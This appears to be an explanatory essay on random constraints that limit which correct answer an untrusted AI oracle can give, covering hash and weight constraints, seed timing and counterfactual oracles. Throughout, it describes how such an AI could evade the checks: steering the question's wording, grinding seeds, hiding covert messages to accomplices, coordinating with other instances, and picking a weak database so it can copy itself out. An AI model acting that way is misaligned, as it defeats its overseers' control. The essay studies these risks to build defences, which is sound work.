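# Who should draw the random constraints placed on an AI's answer, and when

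## Why a checker adds random constraints to a question

A random constraint is an extra condition, picked by chance, that an answer must meet in addition to answering the question. Computer scientists have used such conditions since the 1980s to reduce a problem's many solutions to one. In AI safety, a few writers have proposed using them to get useful work out of a capable AI system whose aims nobody trusts. Such a system might choose, from all the correct answers, one that serves some end of its own, and a random constraint removes most of that choice.

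In this arrangement, the answerer is the AI system that searches for an answer, and the checker is the person, institution or program that poses the question, applies the constraint and tests the answer. The arrangement suits questions whose answers are much easier to test than to find, such as requests for a mathematical proof, or for a program or design that must meet a written specification.

### What a correctness test leaves open

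On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had worked together to find it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release included no paper, only 17 million lines of source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's standard library states it, and several independent proof checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

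One worry behind Breitner's work, recalled in *Riemann con leche* (2026), was that an AI agent asked for a proof might find a bug in Lean and exploit it instead of proving the statement. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

These checks guard against a false proof, but they don't determine which true proof the answerer gives. Nothing suggests that Alpöge's proof contains anything except mathematics, but a text of that size can be written in many ways. If only one line in a thousand allowed two interchangeable wordings, at least 2^17,000 versions of the library would pass the same tests. An answerer could choose among them to hide a message to a reader or to another AI system. The danger is plainer with programs and designs, since two programs can both meet a specification while one has a weakness that the answerer knows how to exploit later.

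Let S, the passing set, be all the answers that would pass the checker's ordinary test. Let D, the favoured set, be the few answers in S that someone, usually the answerer, wants chosen for a reason that isn't part of the question. The ordinary test accepts any answer in S, so an unconstrained answerer that wants to give an answer from D can do so and pass.

### The genie and the filter

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was already using the Riemann hypothesis as his example in 2010, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2010). He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and can speak only through a filter its owner programs. The owner can release the genie into another world or destroy it, and the genie cares more about which of these happens than about anything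 else.

A filter that lets through any valid proof is unsafe because the proof might also encode a threat or manipulation. Christiano therefore had the filter report only one bit, whether the genie had supplied a valid proof, and report it after exactly ten minutes so that the timing conveyed no information. With a fresh genie for each question, the owner could rebuild a proof from these yes-or-no reports, for instance by always asking about the first valid proof in dictionary order. This takes about two questions per bit of the proof.

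Random constraints reduce the number of questions to about 80 for a proof of length a trillion. The owner first finds the right length by binary search, halving the range with each question. Then the owner adds random constraints that each rule out half of all possible proofs. If N proofs exist, about N/2^k of them satisfy k constraints, and a second binary search finds the k at which one or two are left. In the last round the filter lets a whole message out, because by then the genie can find only one that will pass. A commenter, jimrandomh, explained that the proof checker already ensures correctness, and the procedure removes the "degrees of freedom besides correctness".

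Christiano later withdrew the scheme. Both binary searches work only if every genie delivers a proof whenever it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the genies might coordinate without any contact, by each predicting that the others would reason the same way. Some could then keep silent, and be destroyed for it, so that a harmful message got out in a later round. Christiano first replied that no genie would gain anything by sacrificing itself. He then edited *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* to concede that nobody knew how to prove a statement of the form "a rational agent will do X", and later edited it again to say that the scheme does not work at all.

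The argument about the genies' motives failed. Random constraints still reduce the number of possible answers, regardless of which ones the answerer prefers. That claim rests on counting, so the withdrawal doesn't affect it.

### The hash constraint and its two bounds

Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, based a proposal on the counting argument alone. The answerer is an "Oracle", a black box that may be arbitrarily powerful and may be pursuing the wrong goal. The checker accepts any answer that scores better than some threshold, and S is the set of those answers. Fischer assumes that D is tiny compared with S, because an answer that serves a second purpose extremely well has to meet a second demanding standard, and few answers do that by accident.

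The checker uses a hash function h, which maps every possible answer to one of m values. The hash constraint requires that h map the answer to one given value, say 0. The random bits that determine h are called the seed, and the members of S that satisfy the constraint are called the survivors. One way to build h is to treat the answer as a string of bits and impose several conditions on it. For each condition, the seed determines a random set of positions in the string and whether the number of ones there must be odd or even. Half of all strings meet any one condition, so thirty conditions together give m = 2^30.

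The hash function must be strongly universal, which means that each answer is equally likely to get any of the m values, with probability 1/m for each, and that the values of any two different answers are independent. Odd-or-even rules of this kind have both properties. They don't require cryptography, and the seed can be short because its length grows with the length of the answer. Tossing a separate coin for every possible answer would be impractical.

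The first bound concerns the favoured answers. Each member of D survives with probability 1/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(some member of D survives) ≤ |D|/m.

The second bound concerns the risk of asking for too much. Let X be the number of survivors. Its average is |S|/m. Each answer contributes a variance of (1/m)(1 − 1/m), and because any two answers are independent the variances add up to |S|(1/m)(1 − 1/m). Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity strays from its average by t or more with probability at most its variance divided by t². Having no survivors at all means straying by the full average, so t = |S|/m, and the division gives

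P(nothing in S survives) ≤ (m − 1)/|S|.

Suppose that S has 2^40 members, about a trillion, that D has 2^10, and that the checker sets m = 2^30. The probability that at least one favoured answer survives is at most 2^−20, about one in a million. The probability that no answer in S survives is at most about 2^−10, or one in a thousand. On average, 1,024 answers survive, with a standard deviation of 32.

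The answerer may still pick any of those survivors, so it keeps 10 of its original 40 bits of choice. The first bound also applies if the answerer ranks the answers more finely than favoured and indifferent, because D can be any top slice of the ranking. The best 2^20 answers, the top millionth of S, contain a survivor with probability at most 2^−10. The answerer can therefore expect to get around the best answer in a thousand by its own ranking, instead of the best in a trillion it would have had without the constraint.

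Raising m leaves less choice among the answers, but it reduces one risk by increasing the other. The product of the two bounds is always about |D|/|S|, here 2^−30, so lowering one bound raises the other by about the same factor. At m = 2^40, one answer survives on average, and the second bound guarantees nothing. Fischer points out that in this limit the checker is in effect drawing one acceptable answer at random. This approximates a quantilizer, a design from earlier safety research in which an agent picks at random from the top few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one.

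Choosing m is the weak point, as Fischer admits, because the checker knows neither |S| nor |D|. In the example, both bounds stay at one in a thousand or better only if m is between 2^20 and 2^30, so overestimating |S| by more than a factor of a thousand could break the guarantee. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from easier problems with known solutions, and hopes that the real gap between |D| and |S| is wide enough for a rough estimate to work.

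Padding makes the estimate harder. Suppose every answer in the example has room for 30 bits of irrelevant variation, such as comments, variable names or the order of independent steps. S then has 2^70 members and D has 2^40. With m still at 2^30, about a thousand versions of favoured answers meet the constraint, and the answerer can find one by choosing the content it wants and varying the padding until the hash matches. To restore the old bounds, the checker has to raise m to 2^60 or remove the padding by putting every answer into a standard form before applying h. For a Lean proof, that might mean deleting comments and renaming variables by a fixed rule, though two different arguments for the same lemma would still count as different answers.

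Random constraints also make an answer harder to find. Unless the answerer can exploit the structure of h, it has to go through roughly m valid answers to find one that survives, which could mean producing a billion different proofs. One commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* noted that the extra constraint might force people to train a stronger system than the question itself needed, which is an odd result for a safety measure. Fischer replies that the guarantee is meant for the worst case. Against a limited answerer, a smaller m might be enough if it made the surviving answers it favours too hard to find while leaving ordinary ones within reach. Fischer had not worked out when that would hold.

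### Weights in place of a hash

A checker can use weights to avoid guessing the size of S. Suppose each answer is a set of elements chosen from n possible ones, such as the links in a network. The seed gives every element a random whole-number weight from 1 to N, and the weight constraint requires the answer in S with the smallest total weight. Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1987 that, for any S, this lightest answer is unique with probability at least 1 − n/N.

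The proof starts by fixing the weights of all elements except one, x. Let a be the weight of the lightest answer without x, and let b be the weight of the lightest answer with x, leaving out x's own weight. An answer with x and an answer without it can tie for lightest only if x weighs exactly a − b. That number does not depend on the weight of x, which is equally likely to be any of N values, so x has that weight with probability at most 1/N. Two different lightest answers must differ in at least one of the n elements, so a tie has probability at most n/N. With a thousand elements and weights up to a million, the lightest answer is unique with probability at least 99.9%.

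Asking for the lightest answer has advantages over a hash constraint. It needs no estimate of |S|, it always leaves at least one answer, and it nearly always singles out exactly one, which a hash constraint with m close to |S| often fails to do. But the checker also has to verify that the answer is the lightest. Testing a hash constraint takes one evaluation of h. Adding up an answer's weight is just as easy, but it doesn't show that no lighter answer exists. An answerer could submit a favoured answer and claim it is the lightest, and the constraint has no effect unless the checker has separate proof of minimality.

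For some problems, it is easy to prove that an answer is the best one. *Observables of random spanning trees in random environment* (2025) sets out two fast methods for one such problem, finding the lightest tree of links that connects all the points of a network. But a checker who can run such a method hardly needs the answerer. This is unlikely to work when the answer is itself a proof. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested asking for a proof together with a proof that it was the shortest, but Christiano doubted that even a very intelligent system could supply the second part.

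The weights also give the members of S unequal chances of being lightest. An acceptable answer with one element is lighter than one with two other elements about five times in six. Answers of equal size can have unequal chances too. Four points, each linked to every other, have 16 connecting trees, of which 4 are stars (one point links to the other three) and 12 are chains. A uniform draw would give every tree a chance of 1 in 16. Under random weights, leaving ties aside, each star has a chance of 12 in 180 and each chain 11 in 180. The difference persists in large networks. *Observables of random spanning trees in random environment* cites a result that the lightest tree approaches a different limiting shape from the Brownian tree, which is the limit for trees drawn uniformly.

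A bias of one part in eleven is harmless in itself. The five-to-one bias is more worrying because it depends on how the question divides answers into elements, and anyone who influences that division can make a favoured answer short. The hash constraint gives every member of S the same chance of surviving.

### How much harm a small choice can do

The writer Gwern, commenting on Fischer's post, argued that even one bit of remaining choice, let alone ten, could be too many. In Gwern's example, the answerer draws up a plan for curing cancer that needs a database. Two products would do equally well, but one has a history of shipping with default passwords. The answerer picks that one, and every line of the plan still looks reasonable. The users forget to change the password, strangers copy the answerer off the database, and it is loose on the internet by the next morning.

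Another commenter replied that two surviving plans let the answerer choose between them, but don't let it set one bit of the plan as it likes. Chance picked out both plans, and they may well agree on the database. Fischer accepted this and added that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it first appears.

The reply is correct, but how much it helps depends on how common the harmful feature is. Suppose half of all acceptable plans use the weak database. A single random survivor uses it with probability 1/2, and at least one of two independent survivors uses it with probability 3/4. With the 1,024 survivors of the earlier example, the answerer is almost certain to find one that uses it. If ten such either-or features are spread independently over S, about one of those survivors will have all ten set the way the answerer wants. For common features, then, ten bits of choice among random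 survivors let the answerer choose about ten settings. But a harm that needs thirty such features set in a particular way occurs in only one answer out of 2^30, which is the D of the example, so the probability that at least one of the 1,024 survivors contains it is at most 2^−20.

Gwern also objected, more broadly, that the harmful feature is often common. Most plans for most purposes leave out security measures that nobody asked for, so even a perfectly random plan would be insecure, whatever the choice of m. Fischer agreed that the method fits only questions whose typical answer is safe, and held that ordinary carelessness is a much easier problem than an adversary of superhuman intelligence. Another commenter doubted that D is small for any task ambitious enough to change the world's position on AI, since such tasks tend to involve technology that could also be used to take over the world.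 Formal proofs came out of the discussion as the best fit, which seems right because a randomly chosen proof of a theorem is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

Neither Christiano nor Fischer tried the idea on a real model, and nobody else appears to have published an experiment. The two bounds are theorems, but experiments have yet to establish whether D is small for a question that someone would actually ask, or whether a current model could find a survivor at a useful m.

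### What the draw has to guarantee

The theorems also assume that the seed is random and unrelated to the question or to anyone's preferences, because both bounds hold S and D fixed and average over all possible seeds. In practice, someone has to draw the seed at a particular time, with or without observers. Three requirements follow, and every way of drawing the seed can be judged by them.

The answerer must not be able to predict the seed. If it knows h before the question's wording is fixed, and has any influence over that wording, it can push for a version that lets a favoured answer meet the constraints.

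The checker must not be able to influence the seed, because checkers have favourite answers too. A company, for example, may prefer the answer that suits its product. With m = 2^30, a checker who tries seeds in private needs about a billion attempts to find one under which a particular answer satisfies the constraints, and an ordinary computer can make that many.

An outsider must be able to verify the draw afterwards. Anyone with the seed and the answer can recompute the hash, but a correct hash shows only that this answer fits this seed. It doesn't show whether the seed was the first one drawn or the billionth, or whether the answerer had seen it a week before. An outsider needs evidence about where the seed came from and when. The more tightly a checker guards the seed to keep the answerer from predicting it, the less of that evidence others can collect.

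## Choosing the moment: before the question, after it, or after the answer

An exchange between a checker and an answerer has five events: a developer trains the answerer, the checker fixes the question, someone draws the seed, the answerer sees the seed, and the answerer gives its answer. The draw can come at almost any point, even before training or after the answer. Its timing determines the answerer's foreknowledge, meaning what the answerer knows about the seed while the question can still change.

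An answerer has to know a hash constraint to search for an answer that meets it. Fischer notes in *How to safely use an optimizer* that writing h openly into the Oracle's objective makes the Oracle's job easier. A hash constraint can therefore stay hidden only until the search begins, unless the checker uses it to filter finished answers. In that case, the answerer would have to submit about m valid answers to get one accepted.

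### A rule fixed for ever

Instead of making a random draw, the checker can use a fixed rule that prescribes one answer to each question, such as "the shortest valid proof, and the first in dictionary order if there are several". There is then no draw for anyone to rig or for an outsider to audit.

Christiano's yes-or-no filter can extract this answer one bit at a time. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the owner asks for proofs of length 1, 2 and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0 or, if that fails, with 1, keeps the bit that worked, and finds the next one the same way. At two questions per bit, a trillion-bit proof takes two trillion questions. Christiano's random constraints need far fewer, but they return a random valid proof rather than one chosen by a fixed rule.

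The bit-by-bit method actually finds the first proof that the genies are willing to supply. A fixed order also makes it easier for them to coordinate without communicating, the danger Yudkowsky had raised. One commenter pointed out that they could all choose the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message, and deliberately fail whenever a question called for a different proof. The commenter suggested using genies with opposed goals, or asking only questions that have a single answer.

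*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) describes a way to get a prescribed answer without relying on anyone's motives. A powerful but untrusted prover, corresponding to the answerer, interacts with a fast, randomized verifier, corresponding to the checker. Every solvable question x has one canonical answer s(x). With a cooperative prover, the verifier must output s(x) with probability at least 2/3. With any other prover, it must either output s(x) or reject with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the exchange can make errors arbitrarily rare, so a dishonest prover can still refuse to answer but has almost no chance of getting a different valid answer accepted.

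If answers are quick to test, the canonical answer can be the first valid one in dictionary order. The prover must then show that the number of earlier valid answers is zero. That number is a sum over exponentially many strings, and the Sum-Check protocol removes one variable from the sum in each round. The prover states a partial sum as a polynomial in that variable, the verifier picks a random value for it, and the prover has to stay consistent with that value. At the end, the verifier can do the one remaining calculation alone. The number of rounds grows with the length of the answer, and the prover needs enough computing power to count over all strings, which is generally much harder than finding one valid answer.

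Some problems need only a fixed number of rounds. One is graph isomorphism, where the task is to relabel the points of one network so that it becomes another. Many relabellings may work, and the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues yields the first. It rules out every earlier relabelling with a series of tests that check whether two networks are different. *Hashing Functions can Simplify Zero-Knowledge Protocol Design (too)* (Damgård, Goldreich and Wigderson, 1994) describes such a test. The verifier makes n randomly relabelled copies of each network, shuffles them all together and asks the prover which network each copy came from. A powerful prover gets every copy right if the networks differ, but can only guess if they don't.

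Few researchers expect fixed-round protocols for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose answers are quick to test, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a protocol would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of increasingly hard classes of problems, to its third level. Finding a formal proof of limited length is NP-complete, so a checker who wants the first proof of a theorem probably has to accept many rounds. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives less demanding protocols for problems that computers can already solve in polynomial time. Except in linear programming, its provers do at most a constant factor more work than the best known deterministic solver, and the verifier confirms the canonical answer faster than it could have found one. However, a checker rarely needs a powerful AI for such problems.

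The answerer knows a fixed rule completely, and may have known it since training. The rule has no random seed to average over, so the bound |D|/m does not apply. If someone can word the question so that a favoured answer comes first, the rule selects that answer every time. For example, if the rule selects the shortest program that meets a specification, and the specification allows calls to a particular software library, the selected program may well use that library. The shortest program can be bad even if the specification is worded honestly, because leaving out safeguards makes a program shorter.

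### A seed known before the question

Suppose the checker publishes a seed on Monday and writes the question on Tuesday with the answerer's help. This is a natural way to work with an AI agent that drafts specifications or splits a large task into smaller ones. Both bounds for the hash constraint assume that S and D stay fixed while the seed varies, but here S and D can depend on the seed.

Let q be the number of wordings among which the answerer can steer the question, and suppose that no wording has more than |D| favoured answers. The answerer succeeds if a favoured answer survives under at least one wording. Adding up the probabilities gives

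P(a favoured answer survives under some wording) ≤ q|D|/m.

In the earlier example, |D| was 2^10 and m was 2^30, so the chance that a favoured answer survived was at most one in a million. Twenty independent either-or choices in the wording give q = 2^20, which raises the bound to 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. If each wording has its own favoured answers and their hash values are independent, the answerer has about a 63% chance of finding a wording under which a favoured answer survives. Raising m to 2^50 would restore the one-in-a-million bound, but S has only 2^40 members, so only about one draw in a thousand would leave any survivor. The bound on having no survivors also grows by a factor of q, so an answerer that prefers a failed draw can search for a wording that causes one.

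Rewording the question helps the answerer only if it changes which strings count as favoured answers. Replacing "find" with "produce" usually leaves S and D unchanged. But renaming a function that every program has to define changes every answer, so every favoured answer gets a new hash value.

Partial foreknowledge of the seed weakens the bound only by a limited factor. If the answerer's advance information can take at most 2^j values, the answerer can make at most 2^j plans, so the bound is at most 2^j|D|/m, however many wordings are available. Ten leaked bits, for example, can raise a bound of one in a million to about one in a thousand. Overall, foreknowledge multiplies the original bound by at most q or 2^j, whichever is smaller. The checker can keep the original bound by either fixing the question before the answerer learns anything about the seed or giving the answerer no influence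 over the question.

The type of hash function determines how much work the answerer must do to exploit its foreknowledge. With odd-or-even rules it must do very little, because each rule is a linear equation in the bits of the answer. Suppose every answer must contain an identifier, and the answerer can choose 40 bits of that identifier through the wording of the question. It writes out a favoured answer with those bits left unknown and solves the 30 equations. Random equations of this number in 40 unknowns have a solution more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer finds it in a fraction of a second. The answerer then proposes the wording that requires this identifier, and its favoured answer is certain to satisfy every rule. A larger m barely helps, since 60 equations require only about 70 free bits.

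A cryptographic hash function allows no such algebraic shortcut, so the answerer has to try combinations of wording and favoured answer until one gives the preferred result. This private search is called grinding, and it takes about m trials. At m = 2^30, that is about a billion hash evaluations, which an ordinary computer can manage.

*Randomness Condensers for Efficiently Samplable, Seed-Dependent Sources* (Dodis, Ristenpart and Vadhan, 2012) analyses the same problem in general form. It starts from randomness extractors, functions that use a random seed to turn an uneven but unpredictable input into nearly uniform bits. The output is no longer guaranteed to be nearly uniform if the seed can influence the input. The paper's example is a hardware random number generator that stores its seed and takes its input from the timing of events inside the same computer. The generator's computations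 affect those timings, so the input becomes correlated with the seed.

Their attack is a form of grinding. An adversary with t times the extractor's computing time can try random inputs until the first bits of the output come out as it wants, which fixes about log₂ t bits. They also show that strongly collision-resistant hash functions, for which finding two inputs with the same output is as hard as possible, lose only on the order of log₂ t bits. If the output falls β bits short of full unpredictability, an event that has probability p under a uniform draw can have probability at most 2^β · p. A loss of 20 bits could therefore raise a chance of one in 2^30 to one in 2^10, the same factor as a choice among 2^20 wordings.

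The attack applies to random constraints without change, but the reassuring result only partly applies. Dodis and colleagues require the input to stay highly unpredictable even to someone who knows the seed. An answerer that always submits one favoured answer doesn't meet that condition. They also limit the adversary's computing power, because an unlimited adversary can always find inputs that defeat the function. Fischer wanted a guarantee against an arbitrarily powerful Oracle, and no hash function can provide that guarantee when the Oracle knows the seed and controls the question.

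In the extreme case, there is no seed, and everyone uses one published hash function for everything. An answerer could have seen that function in its training data. *Seedless Condensers for Efficiently Samplable Sources* (Freitag, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) shows that a fixed function can still lose only logarithmically many bits when the adversary has limited computing power, assuming that finding many inputs with the same output is nearly as hard as it could be. The paper also shows that the usual kind of security proof, a black-box reduction from a standard assumption, cannot establish such a result. A checker who used a fixed function would therefore have to rely on a strong assumption about it, whereas a fresh seed allows a counting argument.

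### One seed for many questions

A seed that was fresh for one question is no longer fresh for the next. Dodis and colleagues warn against generating a seed once and using it for all later extractions, and the same reasoning applies here. The first answer depends on the seed and may well influence the second question. For example, a checker who receives a useful lemma or a new software library will often ask for something that builds on it. The answerer can plan for this even if the checker writes every question alone.

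Reusing a seed is safer within a batch of questions that the checker fixed before the draw. If the batch has a thousand questions, and each has at most a 2^−20 chance of letting a favoured answer through, the chance that any of them does is at most about one in a thousand. This bound comes from adding up the probabilities, so it holds whether or not the questions share a seed. But a shared seed makes failures cluster, because if the same favoured answer fits many of the questions, one unlucky draw lets it through in all of them.

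Reusing a seed also saves little, because thirty odd-or-even rules on a million-bit answer need only about thirty million random bits, or less than four megabytes. The checker should draw a new seed for every question, except in a batch fixed beforehand.

### A seed drawn between the question and the search

If the checker fixes the question, then draws the seed and shows it to the answerer, both bounds hold as originally stated. They hold even if the answerer knows the whole seed during its search and has unlimited computing power. The hash function only has to be strongly universal, as odd-or-even rules are.

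Software for counting solutions already shares a seed in this way. An approximate model counter estimates how many solutions a logical formula has by adding random odd-or-even rules until few solutions remain, then scaling that number back up. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024), an untrusted program does the counting and returns a certificate, which a checker made of verified code tests. Both receive the same random seed, and the checker uses it to draw all the random bits for the rules at the start. For 100 variables, 99 × 101 = 9,999 bits are enough for each repetition of the count. If a faulty program always returns invalid certificates, the checker reports an error for every seed instead of a count.

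For an AI's answer, fixing the question means fixing everything that determines S, including the wording, the version of the test program, the format of the answer and any threshold it has to reach. The checker also has to fix m. Suppose the answerer asks for a clarification after seeing the seed, and the checker could reasonably settle the point in four ways. The answerer may be able to steer that decision, so q becomes 4 and a favoured answer can be four times as likely to survive. One such decision does little harm to a bound of one in a million, but twenty either-or decisions after the draw would make the bound useless.

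D has to be fixed as well, and this is harder to ensure. Suppose the answerer has an accomplice who knows the seed and will read the answer. They can agree beforehand that choosing the seventh survivor in dictionary order means "seven". The draw then determines which answer carries which message, so |D|/m no longer limits what the answerer can do. With 1,024 survivors, the answerer can send ten bits under any seed. A larger m shortens the message by leaving fewer survivors.

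The checker could also draw the seed before the question is asked and keep it sealed until later. This prevents the answerer from knowing the seed in advance, but a checker who has looked at it can still cheat by fitting the question to it.

### A seed revealed row by row

If a question takes shape gradually and the checker can't wait until every detail is settled, the checker can reveal the odd-or-even rules one at a time. Suppose there are k rules, so that m = 2^k, and the answerer has seen i of them when the question becomes final. At worst, it has steered the question so that all its favoured answers meet those i rules. Each remaining rule removes any given favoured answer with probability 1/2, so the probability that at least one survives is at most |D|/2^(k−i). With |D| = 2^10 and ten of thirty rules already public, this bound is about one in a thousand, however many wordings the answerer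 could choose from.

Cryptographers reveal hash functions in the same gradual way in interactive hashing. A sender holds a string of n bits, and the sender and a receiver want to end up with a pair of strings that includes the sender's, without the sender being able to control both. In the simplest method, the receiver sends a hash function that maps exactly two strings to each value, and the sender replies with the value of its string.

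This fails if the sender waits to see the function before choosing its string. Suppose n = 40 and the sender favours a particular set of 2^30 strings. About half a million pairs of favoured strings will each share a hash value, and the sender can pick one of these pairs. Haitner and Reingold (2012) note in *A New Interactive Hashing Theorem* that such pairs are easy to find for many families of hash functions, including linear ones.

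Moni Naor, Rafail Ostrovsky, Ramarathnam Venkatesan and Moti Yung devised a protocol that prevents this. *Constant-Round Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model* (Ding, Harnik and colleagues, 2007) describes it. The receiver draws n − 1 odd-or-even rules, none of which follows from the others. It sends one rule per round, and the sender must reply "odd" or "even" for its string before seeing the next. After the last round, exactly two strings fit all the replies. Each reply commits the sender to part of its choice before it knows the remaining rules.

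In *Information-Theoretic Interactive Hashing and Oblivious Transfer to a Storage-Bounded Receiver* (2015), Cachin, Crépeau and colleagues calculated how much this helps. If the sender favours a fraction f of all strings, the probability that both final strings are favoured is at most 15.6805 · f, whatever the sender's strategy. In the 40-bit example, f is 2^−10, so the sender's chance falls from near certainty to at most about 1.5%. The bound can't be much lower than f, because a sender that holds a favoured string and replies honestly gets a favoured partner with probability very close to f.

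The protocol takes n − 1 rounds, which is a lot for a long string, but a stronger hash function can replace most of them. The four-message version by Ding and colleagues starts with a random rearrangement of all strings, drawn so that its values at any n strings are almost independent. The sender can then reveal most of its hash value at once, and an ordinary hash function handles the rest. When the favoured set is fairly large, the receiver has to know its size in advance. Damgård and colleagues also replaced many rounds with hash functions of greater independence, in a protocol for two parties to choose a random string.

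Interactive hashing still lets an answerer choose its answer. As the sender, it supplies the replies itself, so it can pick a string at the start and ensure that string is one of the final two. The other is close to random among all strings, and a random string is almost never a valid proof or program. Under a hash constraint, the checker instead dictates the required value of every rule. The answerer sends no replies between rules, so it can wait for the last rule before it starts searching. Revealing the rules gradually is useful only if the answerer has to commit to something along the way, such as the next part of a specification.

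### A draw after the answer

Once the answerer can no longer change an answer, the checker can draw a seed and use it as a filter. The bound |D|/m still holds, but the checker needs about m finished answers to get one that passes. The checker can also use a late draw to decide what happens to an answer rather than whether it is acceptable.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a random event in this way to deal with predictions that influence their own outcome. If people act on a forecast, several different forecasts might each come true once published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer. If the oracle aims to give the answer most likely to come true, it may choose a phrasing that makes the prediction self-fulfilling.

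In the design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, called a counterfactual oracle, a random event E occasionally hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read its answer. For a question about some quantity F and an answer o, the reward is

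R = I_E · score(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. With a score such as −(F − o)², the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction. The oracle earns nothing by influencing its readers, because it gets no reward when it has any.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because they predicted what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. The correct published forecast for that company was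 10.5, because the company would earn 10.5 if people saw that forecast.

The design depends on the oracle being unable to predict the erasure. If it can predict that none is coming, I_E is zero and every answer earns the same reward, so any slight preference from outside the reward can determine which answer it gives. If it can predict that an erasure is coming, an accurate answer earns the most reward. The automatic system would then record perfect accuracy, while the reward would not constrain any of the answers that people read. Partial information weakens the incentive for accuracy without removing it. If erasures normally happen 1% of the time and a clue lowers the chance to 0.01%, the oracle's expected loss from a bad answer falls by a factor of a hundred.

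The checker can avoid this by storing the answer where the oracle can't change it and drawing the random event afterwards. The source also has to be unpredictable, because a late draw doesn't help if it comes from a software generator whose next output the oracle can work out.

The checker also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, whereas the checker wants a prediction for a world in which they read neither. The same problem arises if two organisations run oracles on related questions and draw their erasures separately, because one oracle's published forecasts then affect the outcomes the other learns from. The organisations could avoid this by sharing one draw.

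In the variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the world model the system plans with, so the oracle has no real erasure to predict. But this requires the builder to control what the system plans for, which a checker can't assume when the answerer's aims are unknown.

In the table, the third column gives the largest factor by which foreknowledge can multiply the bound |D|/m.

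| When the draw happens | What the answerer knows while the question can change | Factor on the bound | What the hash function or draw must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (fixed rule) | The whole rule | No bound applies | No hash; proof that the answer is the canonical one |
| Before the question, including reused seeds | The whole seed | q | Resistance to algebraic shortcuts, and an m too large for grinding; nothing works against unlimited computing power |
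| Before the question, with a partial leak | Advance information with at most 2^j values | q or 2^j, whichever is smaller | Strong universality, if the reduced guarantee is enough |
| After the question, before the search | Nothing | 1 | Strong universality |
| Row by row, with i rules out when the question is final | Those i rules | 2^i | Independently drawn rules |
| After the answer, as a filter | Nothing | 1 | Strong universality, and about m finished answers |
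| After the answer, to decide whether anyone reads it | Nothing | No bound applies | No hash; an event that the answerer cannot predict |

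## Hiding the constraint: what secrecy gives and what it costs

A checker can hide the seed from the answerer, from the people who read the answer, or from the public. Hiding it from the answerer until the question is final keeps the answerer from knowing it in advance. If the checker also hides it while the answerer searches for an answer, the constraint can only filter finished answers.

Hiding the seed from the public blocks less direct ways of learning the constraint in advance. If the seed were public, a supplier who wants its product in the answer might use it when commenting on a draft of the question, and an answerer with internet access could read it. This protection matters only until the question is final, because after that secrecy only stops outsiders from recomputing the hash.

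### Hiding the seed from the reader

A checker might hide the seed from readers to block covert messages, but this only shortens the messages. If an accomplice knows the seed, the answerer can send it ten bits through its choice among 1,024 surviving answers. If the accomplice doesn't know the seed, and so can't tell which answers survived, the answerer can still send seven bits. The two agree beforehand on a fixed function that turns any answer into a seven-bit number. Once the answerer knows the seed, it looks for a survivor whose number is the message. About eight of the 1,024 survivors carry any given message, and the chance that none does is about one in three thousand.

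Engineers know this problem from faulty computer memory. *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) describes memory in which a fraction p of the cells always read 0 or always read 1. If the writer and the reader both know which cells are faulty, they can skip them and store 1 − p bits per cell. Kuznetsov and Tsybakov showed that the capacity is the same when only the writer knows which cells are faulty. *Writing on wet paper* (Fridrich, Goljan and colleagues, 2005) applies the idea to messages hidden in JPEG images. The sender alters only some parts of the image, and the recipient can read the message without knowing which parts.

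A checker who fears covert messages should therefore reduce the number of answers that satisfy the constraint instead of hiding the seed. Hiding the seed also prevents honest readers from checking that the answer meets the constraint.

### Secret coins and public coins

Since 1985, complexity theorists have studied whether a checker gains anything by hiding its random choices from a powerful prover. With secret coins, the checker's messages reveal only part of its randomness, while with public coins the messages are the random bits themselves. The prover still can't predict public coins because, as UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) explains, it sees them only round by round.

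Secret coins look more powerful than public ones. In the test for whether two networks differ, the prover has to say which network a relabelled copy came from. The test depends on secret coins, because a prover that could see them would always answer correctly, even for two identical networks.

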